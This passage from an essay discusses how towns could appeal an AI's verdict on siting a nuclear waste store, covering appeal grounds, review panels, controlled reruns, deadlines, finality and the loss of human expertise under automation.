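1. The verdict relied on a false fact, or missed one that nobody could reasonably have been expected to present earlier, and this could have changed the result.
2. The verdict clearly broke the written rule.
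3. Somebody departed from the sealed procedure.
4. The AI decided something that the residents had not authorised it to decide.

The list leaves out the complaint that the AI should have given the river more weight, because the council would only be rearguing its case. The first ground should cover the farmer, who had a good reason to keep quiet, but not a council that knew about the well all along and withheld the information in case it lost.

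Narrow grounds may look unfair to the loser, but broad ones can make decisions worse. Suppose a share *p* of the AI's verdicts are wrong, and every loser appeals. If reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong verdicts and mistakenly overturn a share *w* of the right ones, the appeal improves matters only if:

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*w*

Suppose an AI gets 10 out of 100 verdicts wrong. Reviewers who can reopen any verdict might correct 6 of the errors but overturn 9 of the 90 sound verdicts, leaving 13 errors. Reviewers who can act only on demonstrable mistakes might correct just 4 of the errors but overturn only about 1 sound verdict, leaving about 7. These figures are invented, and they make sense only for questions that have a right answer, but they illustrate why a very accurate AI needs cautious reviewers.

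The deadline for a challenge has to give the town time to hire a geologist and perhaps drill a hole. Sixty days to file and thirty for a reply seems reasonable, with no building work in the meantime. Abiri adds that silence from the reviewers shouldn't count as a refusal. The town should still be able to raise new evidence of danger after the deadline, for example if water appears in the rock three years later.

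The reviewers can't be the four councils, because three of them have just avoided getting the store. The model shouldn't review its own verdict either, since it would probably repeat any bias that caused the mistake. *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes an Estonian plan for an AI to decide contract claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that it was developing an AI judge, but the design is sensible. The towns could agree beforehand on a panel of three outsiders, including a hydrologist and a lawyer.

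The panel would need time. In Nevada, officials planned to have an AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, with a human referee reviewing each one. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) reports that the aim was to cut the work on each ruling from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes, a referee can't read the hearing transcript and consider whether the claimant was telling the truth before signing the ruling.

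*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* puts the burden of proof on the operator, who must show that the decision was fair. For the towns, it would be better to split this burden. The losing town should have to point to a specific error, and the operator should then have to show that the error made no difference. The operator can easily check this by entering the well in the file and repeating the run with the same model, wordings, document orders and starting number, so that only the well has changed.

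If the verdict stays the same after the correction, it stands. The towns shouldn't allow a rerun when nothing has been corrected. If the model names another town in 30% of runs, every loser would ask for a rerun, since they might win by chance and would have nothing to lose.

If the well changes the verdict, another town gets the store. That town had no reason to dispute the well while the store was going elsewhere, so it must have the chance to do so now, and to raise any mistakes about its own site. To avoid repeated appeals, the panel could ask all four councils for corrections as soon as one of them appeals, then repeat the run once. This would also catch similar errors elsewhere. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. If the well was missing because the official register stops in 1990, other wells are probably missing too.

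### Finality, and getting a decision back

At some point the appeals have to end. The three spared towns can't plan for their own land while the verdict is open, and the waste sits in sheds that weren't designed for it. But mistakes also get harder to correct with time. Changing the verdict before digging starts takes a few months, while changing it after the store is full might cost more than building the store did. So the towns should allow appeals freely at the beginning, and afterwards only on safety. They could also build the store so that engineers can take the waste out again. French law requires that waste in the country's deep nuclear repository stay retrievable for at least a hundred years.

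A decision can also become irreversible because nobody remembers how to make it without the AI. Wuttke and colleagues argue that governments which automate their work gradually lose the staff who used to do it, until they can no longer judge the system or afford to replace it, even if they keep the legal power to switch it off. The danger is slight for a single waste store, because geologists will still be available next year, but it is real if the region uses an AI to site everything for fifteen years and lets its planning office shrink from twenty people to two.

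If the panel then finds a verdict unsound, it can annul the verdict, but the two remaining planners can't run a siting inquiry, so the case goes back to the same AI or to another company's model. The region could hire geologists from elsewhere, but they wouldn't know which farmers have wells and which councils exaggerate, and training people who do would take years. A right of appeal is worth much less when only the body that made the mistake can decide the case again.

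To be able to reverse the delegation, the region needs people who have recently made such decisions themselves, not just checked an AI's, as well as files that people can read without the AI's summaries and a budget for the slower procedure. Planners can maintain this skill inexpensively by deciding a sample of cases before they see the AI's verdict. Their disagreements with the AI would also be useful evidence for anyone who appealed.

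The region would also have to monitor the appeals. If the share that succeed falls from 10% to 1% over the years, the AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have lost the ability to notice its mistakes. The region could find out by putting a few deliberate errors, such as a missing well, into old files and counting how many the reviewers catch.
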